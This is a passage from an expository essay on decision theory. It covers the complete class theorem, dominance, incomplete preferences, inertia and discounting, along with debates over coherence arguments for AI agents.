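Suppose three policies pay (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3) on a coin toss, where the first number is the payoff if the coin lands heads. No policy or mixture of policies dominates (2, 2), because its payoffs add up to 4 and those of every alternative add up to less. With equal weights, (2, 2) scores 2 and the other two policies score 1.5. It is best or tied for best under any weights that give heads between one third and two thirds. The theorem guarantees at least one suitable set of weights, and there are often many.

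The proof resembles the one for sets of utility functions. Apt's *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) gives a version of it for two-player games, in which an opponent's possible moves correspond to the states.

1. Let P be the set of all vectors, available or not, that beat x in every state. P is convex, and it doesn't overlap V, since x is undominated.
2. The separating hyperplane theorem supplies numbers w₁, …, wₙ, not all zero, and a number c, such that the weighted sum is at most c for everything in V and at least c for everything in P.
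3. None of the numbers is negative. If wᵢ were, we could take a vector in P and keep raising its payoff in state i. It would stay in P, but its weighted sum would eventually fall below c.
4. Since x is in V, its weighted sum is at most c. But P contains vectors as close to x as we like, so the weighted sum of x is also at least c. It therefore equals c, and nothing in V scores higher.
5. Dividing the weights by their total makes them add up to 1. They now have the form of probabilities, and the weighted sum has the form of an expected utility.

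Game theorists usually state the result in terms of strict dominance, where one option is better than another in every state. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) calls it the Wald–Pearce lemma: an action is not a best response to any belief if and only if some mixed strategy strictly dominates it.

The theorem is more informative when the agent makes an observation before acting. The weighted sum then splits into parts, one for each observation, because an action taken after one observation makes no difference in states where the agent would have observed something else. After each observation, the agent must choose an action that maximises the weighted sum over the states still possible. Dividing those states' weights by their total is how Bayes' rule updates probabilities. So, at least after any observation whose states have some weight, an agent with an undominated policy acts as if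 it started with one set of probabilities and updated it correctly.

The agent need not believe those probabilities, and an undominated choice can go against the beliefs it does have. Suppose the agent is 99% sure of heads and picks a policy that pays 0 on heads and 3 on tails. Its expected utility is 0.03, when another available policy would have given it 2.97. The choice is still undominated, because no other policy pays as much on tails, and it maximises expected utility for someone who is sure of tails.

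The proof also works when the entries are something other than payoffs in different states. They could be amounts received in successive periods, with a weight for each period, or the utilities that several functions assign to one option.

### When every weight can be positive

Giving a state zero weight amounts to treating it as impossible, and a dominated option can then maximise the weighted sum. If the choice is between (1, 0) and (1, 1) and all the weight is on heads, the two tie, although (1, 1) dominates. If every weight is positive, a dominating option always has a larger weighted sum, so any option that maximises the sum is undominated.

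The reverse is harder. If the options are finitely many policies and all their mixtures, every undominated option maximises some weighted sum with all-positive weights. *A Primer on Strategic Games* credits the game-theoretic version to David Pearce (1984). Che, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, prove it for any polyhedron (a set with flat faces). Each entry in their setting is a different person's utility, but the geometry is the same.

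With finitely many policies, any undominated x maximises some weighted sum of the payoffs in each state, with every weight positive. Starting from x, the agent could move towards another available vector, scale the move up or down, and then throw away any amount of payoff. The resulting changes form a convex cone, which is closed because there are finitely many policies. The cone doesn't contain a gain in a single state i with no change elsewhere, since otherwise some available vector would dominate x. A hyperplane therefore separates that gain from the cone. It gives nonnegative weights that make x optimal, with a positive weight on state i. Averaging the weights found for each state makes them all positive and keeps x optimal.

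If the set of options is curved, the cone may not be closed and the argument can fail. For example, suppose a forecaster must state a probability p that a coin will land heads, and loses (1 − p)² if it does and p² if it doesn't. Answering p = 0 is undominated, since any other answer loses more on tails. But a forecaster who believes heads has some probability q above zero minimises expected loss by answering q, so answering 0 is optimal only for someone who is certain of tails.

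The AI researcher Abram Demski posted a proof that the weights could always be positive. A commenter replied with an example of this kind, and Demski agreed that the hyperplane theorem yields only a weak inequality, whereas his proof had assumed a strict one. He suspected, correctly, that the claim still held when there are finitely many actions.

Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell showed in 1953 that every undominated vector in a closed convex set, even one that maximises no sum with all-positive weights, is a limit of vectors that do. The answer 0, for example, is the limit of the best answers for forecasters who think heads less and less likely. But with three or more entries, a dominated vector can be such a limit too. Che and colleagues showed that a vector in a closed convex set is undominated if and only if it remains after a finite series of rounds, each of which keeps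 only the vectors that maximise some weighted sum among those left from the round before. Some weights can be zero in earlier rounds, but all must be positive in the last. In the choice between (1, 0) and (1, 1), putting all the weight on heads leaves a tie, and a second round with positive weights removes (1, 0).

### Whether the theorem reaches an agent with gaps

Every version so far has assumed that one number measures how good a policy's result is in each state. That assumption requires completeness, and Yudkowsky and Thornley argued about it in the comments under Thornley's post.

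Yudkowsky argued that a money pump can establish the missing assumption, completeness. Whenever an agent can't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped him complete the pump, and the agent would presumably not object because it has no preference. He argued that adding the complete class theorem then gives at least one coherence theorem. Thornley replied that the money pump doesn't force completeness, because an agent can protect itself by remembering what it has turned down. Yudkowsky then asked how this would let the agent avoid the theorem's conclusion.

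Thornley answered that the theorem assumes complete preferences, so it doesn't apply to an agent without them. Yudkowsky objected that one could say the same of a rock, which has no preferences about anything, and he asked for a concrete case of something that steers the future but is neither dominated nor viewable as Bayesian. Thornley said that a rock is the wrong comparison, because one can represent it as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. His own example was an arbitrarily powerful agent that prefers A to A- and has a preferential gap between each of these and B. He then went through the theorem's proof to show why it fails for this agent. Without complete preferences, the agent has no real-valued utility function, so there is no vector of numbers to describe a policy. The proof needs that vector to get a hyperplane, and it needs the hyperplane to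 get the probabilities with which the policy would maximise expected utility.

Thornley is right that the theorem, as normally stated, doesn't apply to this agent. But even without a single utility function, we can give each policy a longer vector if a finite set of utility functions represents the agent's preferences. The vector has one entry for every pairing of a state with a function, so two states and two functions give four entries. The set of available vectors is still convex if the agent can mix policies, and the same proof works. A policy that no alternative beats on these entries therefore maximises some weighted sum of them.

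This result gives Yudkowsky part of what he wanted, but it is much weaker than premise 1 of the coherence argument. The weights account for one choice from one menu, and a different menu may need different weights. They can also favour one utility function in some states of the world and another in others, so the combined utility function may change with the state. And because the agent's preferences are still incomplete, the agent still isn't an expected-utility maximiser in the representation sense.

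### What happens without mixing

Lowering the middle policy's payoffs in the earlier example gives options with the vectors (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3). The two entries are now the utilities that an agent's functions u₁ and u₂ assign to each option, and the agent can't randomise.

Neither (3, 0) nor (0, 3) beats (1, 1) on both entries, so (1, 1) is undominated. But it does not maximise any weighted sum. If the weights add to 1, (1, 1) scores 1, while the better of the other two scores at least 1.5. Adding averages of u₁ and u₂ to the agent's set of functions makes no difference, since each average is a weighted sum.

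Two rules that allowed the same choices on the last section's menus of eggs and albums therefore allow different choices on this one. An agent that refuses an option only if it strictly prefers some alternative (one that its functions unanimously rank higher) may take any of the three. An agent that insists on an option that is best under at least one of those functions can't take (1, 1).

Allowing mixtures makes the rules agree in this example. If the agent can toss a fair coin between (3, 0) and (0, 3), its expected utility is 1.5 under both functions, so both rank the coin toss above (1, 1). With finitely many options and all their mixtures, the positive-weights result shows that the rules always agree, as long as averages of the functions count as members of the set. The pure functions u₁ and u₂ can allow a tie that an average with positive weights would break. The complete class theorem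 therefore depends heavily on convexity. If an agent can choose only definite options, an undominated choice may not maximise any weighted sum.

The choice of (1, 1) does maximise other functions, the simplest being the smaller of the two entries, which is 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for the other two options. Any undominated x on any menu maximises a similar function, which scores each vector v by the smallest of the differences v₁ − x₁, v₂ − x₂ and so on. Here x scores zero, and no option can score higher because it would have to beat x on every entry. With the plain minimum, a dominated option can tie with the one that dominates it, as (1, 1) does with (1, 2). For closed convex sets, Che and colleagues construct a function of this type, the smallest of several weighted sums, for which every maximiser is undominated.

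An agent that maximised the smaller of its two expected utilities would have complete preferences but wouldn't be an expected-utility maximiser. It would value options with expected utilities (3, 0) and (0, 3) at 0 each, but a coin toss between them at 1.5. An expected-utility maximiser can't do that, because a mixture of two options with equal expected utility has the same expected utility as each of them. So showing that an undominated choice maximises some function doesn't show that the function is an expected utility.

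### An undominated refusal to bet

The post *Let's look for coherence theorems* (Valdes, 7 May 2023) tries to state the coherence argument as a precise conjecture. A single player faces a game that can go on for infinitely many turns. Each turn, the player may learn more about a hidden state, which together with the player's actions determines an outcome. Outcomes are only partially ordered. The conjecture is that any strategy that isn't a utility maximisation is dominated by another. A strategy is a utility maximisation if it is the best available under some probabilities over the hidden states and some utility function that respects the ranking of outcomes.

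Valdes disproves this with a game. The hidden state is a whole number. The player either refuses to bet or names a number by counting up one turn at a time and stopping at it. The player loses if that is the hidden number and wins otherwise. Winning is better than refusing, which is better than losing.

Refusing is undominated, because for every number the player might name, there is a state in which naming it loses. To see that refusing is never optimal, set its utility at 0. Let winning have utility a and losing have utility −b, where a and b are any positive numbers, and let p(n) be the probability that the hidden number is n. The expected utility of naming n is

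(1 − p(n))·a − p(n)·b = a − p(n)·(a + b).

This is positive whenever p(n) is less than a/(a + b). The probabilities of infinitely many numbers can't add up to more than 1, so for any positive threshold, some number has a probability below it. Naming some number is therefore always better than refusing. For example, if losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, the player needs a number whose probability is below one in 1,000,001, and any list of 1,000,002 numbers contains one.

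The failure arises because there are infinitely many numbers. Preferential gaps play no part, since the three outcomes are fully ranked. If the hidden number had to lie between 1 and 10, refusing would be optimal for a player who thought all ten numbers equally likely and considered losing at least nine times as bad as winning is good.

One commenter thought the definition of dominance too demanding, because a strategy that refuses every good bet counts as undominated merely because losing is possible. Valdes replied that the complete class theorem uses this notion of dominance, and that one can't appeal to good odds when the theorem was supposed to prove that odds exist. That reply seems fair, but the example relies on comparing refusal only with non-random strategies. Suppose the player names a number at random from the first N. Whatever the hidden number is, the chance of losing is at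 most 1/N, so the expected utility is at least a − (a + b)/N. For large enough N this is positive, and the random strategy dominates refusing.

How large N has to be depends on how bad losing is compared with how good winning is, which the ranking of outcomes doesn't determine. Any random strategy has a positive probability of naming some particular number. If that number is the hidden one, and losing is bad enough, the player would have done better to refuse. So once the utilities are fixed, some mixture dominates refusing, but no single mixture does so for every utility function that fits the ranking. The game is a counterexample to the conjecture as Valdes states it, but not to the version with fixed utilities and mixing.

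### One-turn and bounded games

Valdes also considered weaker versions of the conjecture, and suggested that the complete class theorem would prove it for games in which only the first turn matters. Valdes did not know whether it holds for games with a fixed limit on the number of turns, but thought that these might reduce to the one-turn case.

They do reduce to it, because a player can settle on a complete strategy at the start, which makes the game a single choice among strategies. But the integer game reduces to it too. As Valdes points out, the player either refuses or names a number, and could do so in one turn. So if a turn can offer infinitely many actions, the conjecture fails for both one-turn games and bounded ones. It can hold only if the numbers of states, actions and outcomes are also finite.

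In the finite case, the conjecture is true when the outcomes are fully ranked. Mixing isn't necessary, because the conjecture doesn't fix the utility function. For example, suppose (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3) are dollars received on heads and tails. If each dollar is worth the same, no probabilities make (1, 1) the best option. But a cautious player might assign utility 0 to nothing, 2 to one dollar and 3 to three dollars. The vectors then become (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3), and the middle option is best under equal probabilities.

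The general proof uses an extremely risk-averse utility function. Number the outcomes from worst to best, giving tied outcomes the same number. With n states, choose a number M larger than n and give the outcome with rank k the utility −M⁻ᵏ, so that each step down the ranking multiplies the badness by M. For any undominated option x, give each state the weight Mʳ, where r is the rank of x's outcome in that state.

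- The weighted badness of x is Mʳ × M⁻ʳ = 1 in every state, so its total is n.
- Any option that isn't exactly as good as x in every state must be worse than x in at least one, since otherwise it would dominate x. There it falls at least one rank short, so its weighted badness in that state alone is at least M, which is more than n.

So if we divide the weights by their total, they become probabilities that are positive for every state, and x has the highest expected utility under them. The same utility function works for every undominated option, and only the probabilities change.

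Economists have proved related results for games. Gafarov and Salcedo (2014), in *Ordinal dominance and risk aversion*, observe that for any ranking of outcomes there are utility functions under which repeatedly removing strategies dominated by a pure (non-random) strategy eliminates as many strategies as also removing those dominated by a mixed one. They list Börgers (1993), in *Pure Strategy Dominance*, among earlier work with similar results. *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (2018) uses concave (risk-averse) utility functions to show that each undominated strategy is uniquely best under some belief. Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, bring many such results into one framework and give conditions under which every undominated choice is optimal in some situation. Their framework also covers comparisons between monetary lotteries and between experiments.

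None of this carries over to outcomes with gaps, although partially ordered outcomes are what the conjecture was about. Return to the agent with a gap between every version of the egg (A or A+) and every version of the album (B or B+). A coin toss decides what it gets:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | A | B |
| Y | B+ | B |
| Z | A | A+ |
| V | A+ | A |
| W | B | B+ |

Nothing on the list statewise dominates X, because each alternative leads to an unranked outcome on at least one side of the coin. Suppose that X maximises expected utility for some function u and that both sides of the coin have positive probability. X and Y differ only on heads, so u(A) ≥ u(B+). X and Z differ only on tails, so u(B) ≥ u(A+). But u must also respect the agent's strict preferences, which gives u(B+) > u(B) and u(A+) > u(A). Putting these together,

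u(A) ≥ u(B+) > u(B) ≥ u(A+) > u(A),

which is impossible. Ignoring one side of the coin doesn't help. If tails has zero probability, V is better than X, and if heads has zero probability, W is. So the finite one-turn conjecture is false for definite choices, and this time the gaps are responsible.

An observer can still fit weights to X by treating the agent's tastes as dependent on the coin, as the longer vectors allow. Of the two functions from the last section, v₁ puts the egg two dollars above the album, and v₂ puts the album two dollars above the egg. If v₁ counts on heads and v₂ on tails, X scores 2 + 2 = 4 and each of the others scores 3. But if the coin is fair and the agent's tastes don't change with it, X has an expected utility of 1 under both functions, while Y has 0.5 and 2.5, and Z has 2.5 and 0.5. X is then like (1, 1), because neither Y nor Z beats it under both functions,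 but it isn't best under any weighting of v₁ and v₂. Tossing a second fair coin to decide between Y and Z would give the agent an equal chance of A, A+, B and B+, which it prefers to the equal chance of A and B that X gives.

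## Whether doing nothing is utility maximisation with steep discounting

An agent's preferences can also be incomplete across time, if it wants more of something at every moment but won't trade one moment off against another. Such an agent might turn down every investment, because each one leaves it with less now. In the comments under *Let's look for coherence theorems*, Valdes suggested that never investing is undominated and still maximises a utility function that values each time step far more than the next. The other commenter wasn't convinced, because doing nothing may well be dominated.

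### The energy example

That commenter suspected that counterexamples like the integer game become rare in richer environments, provided the agent's preferences are simple compared with its world. This condition matters because if an agent has enough gaps in its preferences, nothing it does counts as following a dominated plan. For example, suppose someone turns down a first suitor, likes every later one less and ends up alone. If they can't compare being alone with any of the marriages, they haven't followed a dominated plan.

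The commenter imagined a version of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. At each step, its reward is the extra energy accumulated in some region of the universe, and it can't compare rewards at different times. The commenter expected an ordinary AIXI that maximised the area under the energy curve to take in a lot of energy at every step. An undominated strategy that gathered little energy overall but moved a lot at one particular step would be difficult to write, though probably possible.

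Valdes offered "never invest anything" as an intuitive strategy of this kind. The agent values the present so much that it never moves, since moving would use energy. The commenter objected that the reward counts energy in the region, not in the agent's battery. An agent could build things elsewhere and keep the region in the same state as a passive agent would, until energy began to flow in. If the region lost no energy in the meantime, acting would dominate doing nothing. Valdes didn't know whether the example could be made to work, but guessed that such games have undominated strategies that don't maximise any weighted sum of the energy at different times.

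A small model, which neither of them wrote down, settles most of the disagreement. A stream lists the amount of energy in each period, so (0, 3) means no energy now and three units in the next period. The agent weakly prefers one stream to another exactly when it has at least as much energy in every period. For example, the agent prefers (1, 1) to (1, 0) but has a gap between (1, 1) and (0, 3). A set of utility functions, one for each period and counting only that period's energy, together represents this ranking.

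To combine these functions into one, we multiply each period's amount by a positive number, called a period weight, and add the results. In constant-rate discounting, the weights are 1, δ, δ² and so on, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. A smaller δ means steeper discounting.

### When discounting accounts for doing nothing

Suppose an investment costs c units now and returns r units in every later period. Doing nothing is undominated, because investing leaves less energy in the first period. A constant-rate discounter values the investment at

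−c + r(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = −c + rδ/(1 − δ).

This is zero or less exactly when δ ≤ c/(c + r), so under that condition doing nothing is optimal.

If the investment costs 10 units and returns 1 in every later period, any δ up to 10/11, or about 0.91, is low enough for doing nothing to maximise utility. That isn't very steep discounting, since an agent with δ = 10/11 still gives a unit of energy ten periods away 39% of the weight of a unit today. If the investment costs 1 unit and returns 9 in every later period, δ must be 0.1 or less, and a unit ten periods away counts for at most one ten-billionth of a unit today. The discounting therefore has to be steeper when the best available return is higher. The date of the offer makes no difference, because a delay discounts the cost and the returns by the same factor.

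So Valdes is right about investments like these. The model also supports the commenter's hunch that an agent with fewer gaps has to do better overall. Suppose the agent adds up its energy within each block of k periods but doesn't weigh one block's total against another's. It can invest 10 units at the start of a block and get back 1 unit in every later period. With blocks of ten periods, that block ends one unit down, so doing nothing is undominated. With blocks of eleven, that block breaks even and every later block gains, so doing nothing is dominated.

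### When acting costs nothing

Discounting can't explain turning down a free gain. Suppose doing nothing gives payoffs of (1, 1) over two periods, while building a collector outside the region gives (1, 2). If the periods have positive weights w₀ and w₁, building the collector scores higher by w₁, so a discounter would build it however steeply it discounts.

This is the commenter's case, and they are right about it. Who is right about the energy example in general depends on where the start-up energy comes from. Doing nothing is dominated if the agent can find that energy outside the region, but not if it has to draw it from the region.

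Risk complicates this, because in Valdes's conjecture one strategy dominates another only if it does at least as well in every hidden state. A single state in which the collector explodes and drains the region is enough to leave doing nothing undominated. Suppose that with probability p an accident costs the region one unit immediately, and that otherwise the collector adds one unit in the next period. A discounter that maximises expected utility can do nothing if

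p ≥ (1 − p)δ, or δ ≤ p/(1 − p).

If the chance of an accident is one in a million, δ has to be about one millionth, which is very steep discounting. If the accident would take away the unit in the next period, discounting doesn't help, since it shrinks the possible loss and the possible gain equally. Doing nothing is then optimal only if an accident is at least as likely as success. An observer who interprets this agent as an expected-utility maximiser would have to say it is pessimistic, however impatient it is.

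### When returns keep growing

Now suppose the agent can invest at any date s = 0, 1, 2 and so on, using 1 unit of energy at date s to get 2ˢ units at the next date. Doing nothing is undominated, because any plan that invests leaves the agent with less energy at the date of its first investment than doing nothing would. But an agent that discounts at a constant rate, with discount factor δ, does nothing only if δ ≤ 1/2ˢ for every s, which no positive δ satisfies.

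Weights that fall faster and faster do work. One choice gives date s the weight 2 to the power −s(s + 1)/2:

| Date of investment | Weighted cost | Return at next date | Weight of next date | Weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4 | 1/64 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 8 | 1/1024 | 1/128 |

Under these weights, every investment returns exactly half of what it costs, so the agent never invests.

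The weights have to be attached to calendar dates. If the agent restarts the list at each decision, the current period always has weight 1 and the next has weight 1/2. At date 2 it can give up 1 unit for a return worth 4 × 1/2 = 2, so it invests, although at date 0 it planned never to. Both agents could be described as valuing each step far more than the next, but only the one with fixed calendar weights keeps doing nothing.

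Weights like these exist fairly generally. Suppose every alternative to doing nothing starts with a loss of at least some minimum size, and the agent's possible gain at each date is limited. We can then make each date's weight so small that the later gains together never make up for the first loss.

### When the cost can be as small as you like

If first-period losses can be arbitrarily small, there may be no positive weights on the two periods that make doing nothing optimal. Suppose doing nothing gives (1, 1), and for every positive whole number n there is a plan that gives (1 − 1/n, 2): (0, 2), (1/2, 2), (2/3, 2) and so on. Each plan gives less than doing nothing in the first period, so doing nothing is undominated.

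Period weights make doing nothing optimal only if w₁ is at most w₀/n for every n, which no positive w₁ satisfies. No other continuous function that increases with each amount makes doing nothing optimal either. If such a function were at least as high at (1, 1) as at every plan, then by continuity it would also be at least as high at (1, 1) as at (1, 2), which the plans approach, so it would not increase with the second amount.

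A discontinuous utility function can rank doing nothing above every plan. It adds the energy from the two periods, plus a bonus of 1 if the first period's amount is at least 1. Doing nothing scores 3 and the nth plan scores 3 − 1/n. The function respects all the agent's strict preferences, since more energy in either period always raises the score. It might suit an agent whose machine shuts down on less than a full unit. But it isn't a discounting function, because apart from the bonus it counts energy in the two periods equally.

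The case requires that there are infinitely many plans and that (1, 2) is not available. If the list stopped at the thousandth plan, a weight of one thousandth on the second period would be enough. If (1, 2) were available, it would dominate doing nothing.

Even when the menu includes all its limits, there may be no positive weights that make doing nothing optimal. Suppose the plans give (1 − a², 1 + a) for every a from 0 to 1, where a = 0 is doing nothing. When a is small, the investment a² is far smaller than the return a. Doing nothing would be optimal only if w₁ were at most a·w₀ for every positive a, which again rules out positive weights. But doing nothing still maximises a continuous increasing function of the two amounts, x and y. The function is x + (y − 1)² when y is at least 1 and x − (y − 1)² when y is below 1. Every plan then scores 1 − a² + a² = 1, so doing nothing ties for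 best.

Valdes's guess about weighted sums is therefore correct. The last section's menu of (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3) is an even simpler example, if we read its options as borrowing, doing nothing and investing. A discounter refuses to invest only if δ is at most 1/2, and refuses to borrow only if δ is at least 2. No discounter refuses both, because discounting steeply enough to make investing unattractive also makes borrowing very attractive.

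### Inertia without discounting

An agent that turned down both the loan and the investment might be sticking with what it had. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, calls this inertia. The paper, first circulated in November 1986, combines gaps in belief with the assumption that a person leaves the status quo only for something they prefer. Without this assumption, Bewley says, choices between incomparable options would be arbitrary.

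Bewley was trying to explain some economic behaviour that is hard to account for with expected-utility theory. For example, people with the same information often disagree about what to do but rarely bet against each other. With inertia, two such people bet only if the lowest probability one gives to an event is higher than the other's highest.

The paper describes inertia as "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality" rather than deriving it from rationality, and says that choosing something incomparable to the status quo would be equally rational. So we can't predict that an agent will do nothing just because its preferences have gaps. It might flip a coin, or take whichever option came first in the list.

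It isn't always obvious what the status quo is, either. If a person plans their whole life in advance, allowing for every possible offer, no option ever arrives as something new. Bewley gives three ways round this problem:

- The offer comes as a complete surprise, and the status quo is the plan that the person was already following.
- The person expected the offer but can still recognise it as new, and the plan takes it up only if doing so is an improvement.
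- The person can't plan for everything, makes rough plans, and drops them only when they need to in order to do better.

Bewley proves that, for offers the person expects, some undominated plan has inertia if the new opportunities are independent of the person's other affairs. Without an assumption of that kind, there may be no such plan.

Inertia can also lead to a dominated plan if the person ignores an offer they could have foreseen. In Bewley's example, someone borrows against a future income of either 3 or 5, and puts the chance of the lower income between one in six and one in three. Insurance may become available later, paying two units if income is low in exchange for one unit if it is high. Someone who ignores this possibility can reasonably borrow 2. Buying insurance then isn't a clear improvement, so an inert person turns it down. But borrowing slightly more at the start and buying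 some insurance if it was offered would have been better at every probability in the range, however unlikely the offer was.

### Offering the trade in reverse

An inert agent and a steep discounter both refuse to give up (1, 1) for (0, 3). We can tell them apart by starting each with (0, 3) and offering (1, 1), which the discounter will accept and the inert agent will refuse. Bewley's examples are mostly about uncertainty, but his inertia rule applies directly to choices over time.

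Since the discounter refused the first trade, its δ is at most 1/2. If δ is below 1/2, the discounter prefers (1, 1) and accepts the reverse trade. The inert agent refuses because the trade would leave it with less energy in the second period.

A discounter with δ exactly 1/2 is indifferent and might refuse both trades. Adding a tenth of a unit to the second period of whichever stream is on offer rules this out. An agent that keeps (1, 1) when offered (0, 3.1) must have a δ of at most 0.476, and an agent that keeps (0, 3) when offered (1, 1.1) must have a δ of at least 0.526, so no discounter refuses both. An agent that maximises any single utility function of the streams and prefers more energy in each period can't refuse both either. The reason is the same as for the agent that kept whichever of the egg and the album it had, whose choices no single function fitted.

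The test also answers an argument, described by Bewley, that behaviour can never reveal incomparability. According to this argument, someone who chose x over y seems to reveal indifference by accepting a small bribe to switch, or a preference by refusing it. That may be so if we observe only one starting point, but an inert agent refuses the bribe whichever option it starts with, while an agent with a complete ranking that valued the bribe would accept it from at least one starting point. Unlike the earlier two-menu test, which varied what was on offer, this test varies what the agent already has.

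An inert agent can still accept some offers. Suppose an agent moves only if moving is better at every discount factor from 0.3 to 0.6. It makes an investment that pays back once, in the next period, only if the return is above 233%, because at a factor of 0.3, 1 unit now must bring in more than 1/0.3 units later. It takes out a one-period loan only if the interest rate is below 67%, because at a factor of 0.6, it must repay less than 1/0.6 units for each unit borrowed. At rates in between, it neither invests nor borrows. A discounter with a single factor has no such range. With δ = 0.4, it invests at any return above 150% and borrows at any rate below 150%.

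Bewley finds the same kind of range in bets on uncertain events. An inert agent would buy the rain ticket described earlier for less than 30 cents, sell it for more than 60 cents, and do neither at prices in between.

### Spreads that do not come from gaps

In the comments under Thornley's post, a defender of incomplete preferences described this range as an ordinary bid–ask spread, the difference between the price at which a trader buys and the price at which they sell. An agent that can't rank an apple against a banana will still swap its apple for a banana and $10,000. Refusing some smaller sum doesn't mean it is throwing money away. The commenter also pointed out that people have used uncertainty to justify spreads for expected-utility maximisers.

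This second point weakens the reverse-trade test. Suppose that any trade uses up 0.2 units of the agent's energy now. A discounter with δ = 1/2 would otherwise be indifferent between (1, 1) and (0, 3), so it refuses to swap in either direction unless the sweetener adds more than 0.4 units in the next period. Someone who offers a trade may also know something that the agent doesn't, which would be a good reason to refuse even if the agent's preferences were complete.

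Bewley considers whether this kind of suspicion explains why people who disagree so rarely bet, but finds that hard to reconcile with how fond people usually seem of their own decisions. He also cites experiments by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth (1985), which tended to confirm that when the probability of an event is vague, people bid less for insurance against it than others ask. This happened even when the event would cause a loss to the bidder and not to the seller, which gave the bidder more reason to want insurance.

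An experimenter can remove some of these alternative explanations. Bewley proposes showing participants a photograph of a stranger of unknown age and offering them a series of lotteries that depend on the stranger's age. Each new lottery is an alternative to the last one the participant accepted. The experimenter makes clear that the offers don't depend on the participant's choices, so participants have no reason to suspect a trap. If an agent faces no fees, learns nothing from the offers and still refuses sweetened trades in both directions, preference gaps with inertia look like a better explanation than discounting.

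Bewley acknowledges that the experiment still has a weakness. Participants expect more offers, so none of the lotteries is a surprise, and under his strictest version of inertia it isn't clear that the last lottery they accepted is their status quo. Testing software would presumably be easier, since an experimenter could run fresh copies of it from different starting points.

### Letting utility depend on the starting point

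We could save the utility function by letting it depend on history. For example, we could score each stream by its lowest change in any period relative to the agent's starting stream, and break ties by the total change. Staying put scores 0. Moving from (1, 1) to (0, 3) scores −1, and moving from (0, 3) to (1, 1) scores −2, so the agent refuses both trades. Moving from (1, 1) to (1, 2) also scores 0, but its total change is higher than that of staying put, so the agent moves. An agent that follows this rule refuses every trade that an inert agent refuses, and it takes the free gain.

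One formula covers every starting point here, so it isn't entirely fair to make the usual complaint that history-dependent utility makes an agent's past choices useless for predicting its next ones. But the formula's predictions come from the period-by-period ranking and the status quo. It contains no discounting, and it gives no fixed ranking of (1, 1) and (0, 3), because which one the agent values more changes with the starting point. The formula seems fine for calculating choices, but it is no evidence that the agent had complete preferences over streams all along.

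### What the discounting reading explains

If utility can depend on history without restriction, every agent maximises something. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gave a simple recipe in 2018. Take any policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for every possible history. Let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 if it wouldn't. The policy scores 1 at every step, and any policy that acts differently along the way scores less. (This assumes a fixed number of steps. If one deviation could buy extra steps, it might pay, so the score would then have to stay at 0 after the first deviation.)

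Shah notes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still has content, because most of its axioms concern lotteries. But if we know only which history a policy produces in a world without chance, we have no choices between lotteries to check against the axioms, so we can always say that the agent ranked that history highest.

When the recipe is applied to doing nothing, it assigns 1 to every period in which the agent sits still. This makes doing nothing optimal in all the cases above, including the free collector case, where it goes against the agent's own preferences. So if "doing nothing is utility maximisation" means only that some function of this kind exists, it is true but uninformative about the agent. Period weights are a real restriction because they have to respect the agent's preference for more energy in each period.

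The rock from Yudkowsky's exchange with Thornley shows how little behaviour alone can tell us about preferences. Everything the rock does fits Thornley's reading, on which all its options have the same utility, but it also fits the reading on which the rock has no preferences and all its options are unranked. A constant utility function cannot represent the energy agent, because that agent prefers more energy to less.

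Bewley saw this problem long before the AI debate. He distinguishes doing the best one can for one's interests from the idea that all behaviour maximises some preference, and he doubts that the second is useful even as a definition. If preferring something just means choosing it, then people always do what they want, even when someone is threatening them with violence. Bewley adds that if being rational means acting to achieve one's objectives, someone with no objectives counts as both rational and irrational, because there is nothing for them to achieve or fail to achieve. The rock, too, seems to be both rational and irrational in this sense.

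Katja Grace, in her reply to Shah for AI Impacts, argues that an agent can look coherent from outside without being coherent inside. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying sitting there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Grace expects the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off. She thinks coherence arguments describe a pressure on agents whose actual preferences conflict, which makes some behaviour more likely but rules none out.

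She also gives the example of an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts $1 off for going only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 a week for a membership whose extra classes it can't attend. Shah's recipe can produce a utility function that ranks this sequence highest. But if the assistant wants to save its user money, it still has a reason to change.

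Grace's reply is convincing about the gym, but its implications for an agent that does nothing because of gaps are less clear. If both people in the second car would rather go on either trip than stay where they are, staying is dominated and they have a reason to change. If each would rather stay than go on the other's trip, neither trip dominates staying. Grace also guesses that a creature which is indifferent to buying red balls at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably end up valuing them at exactly twelve. But a gap looks like that kind of range, and an agent that trades only outside the range may lose nothing by keeping it. Grace says that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that coherence arguments may not apply to something with no preferences at all.

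In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez accepts that a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that gives 1 to whatever its twitching actually causes. But he argues that what matters is when it is a good idea to model something as a maximiser, and that in those cases its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to whoever is modelling it.

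By that standard, discounting is sometimes a good model of an agent that does nothing. Suppose an agent has turned down investments with returns of 10%, 50% and 100% per period. If its discount factor δ is one third, it will start investing when returns pass 200%, and it will accept a loan at any interest rate below 200%. Either prediction could be wrong. If both are right, the discount factor explains something that a list of past refusals could not.

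Each higher return that the agent refuses lowers the largest δ that fits its behaviour. Refusing 100% means that δ is at most 0.5, and refusing 900% means that it is at most 0.1. An agent with a δ of 0.1 would give up nine units in the next period for one unit now. In the energy example, it would run down any reserves it could use immediately, even if that left it with much less later. If the agent leaves the reserves alone as well, steep discounting does not explain its refusal to invest.

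## What dominance requires when lotteries mix unranked outcomes

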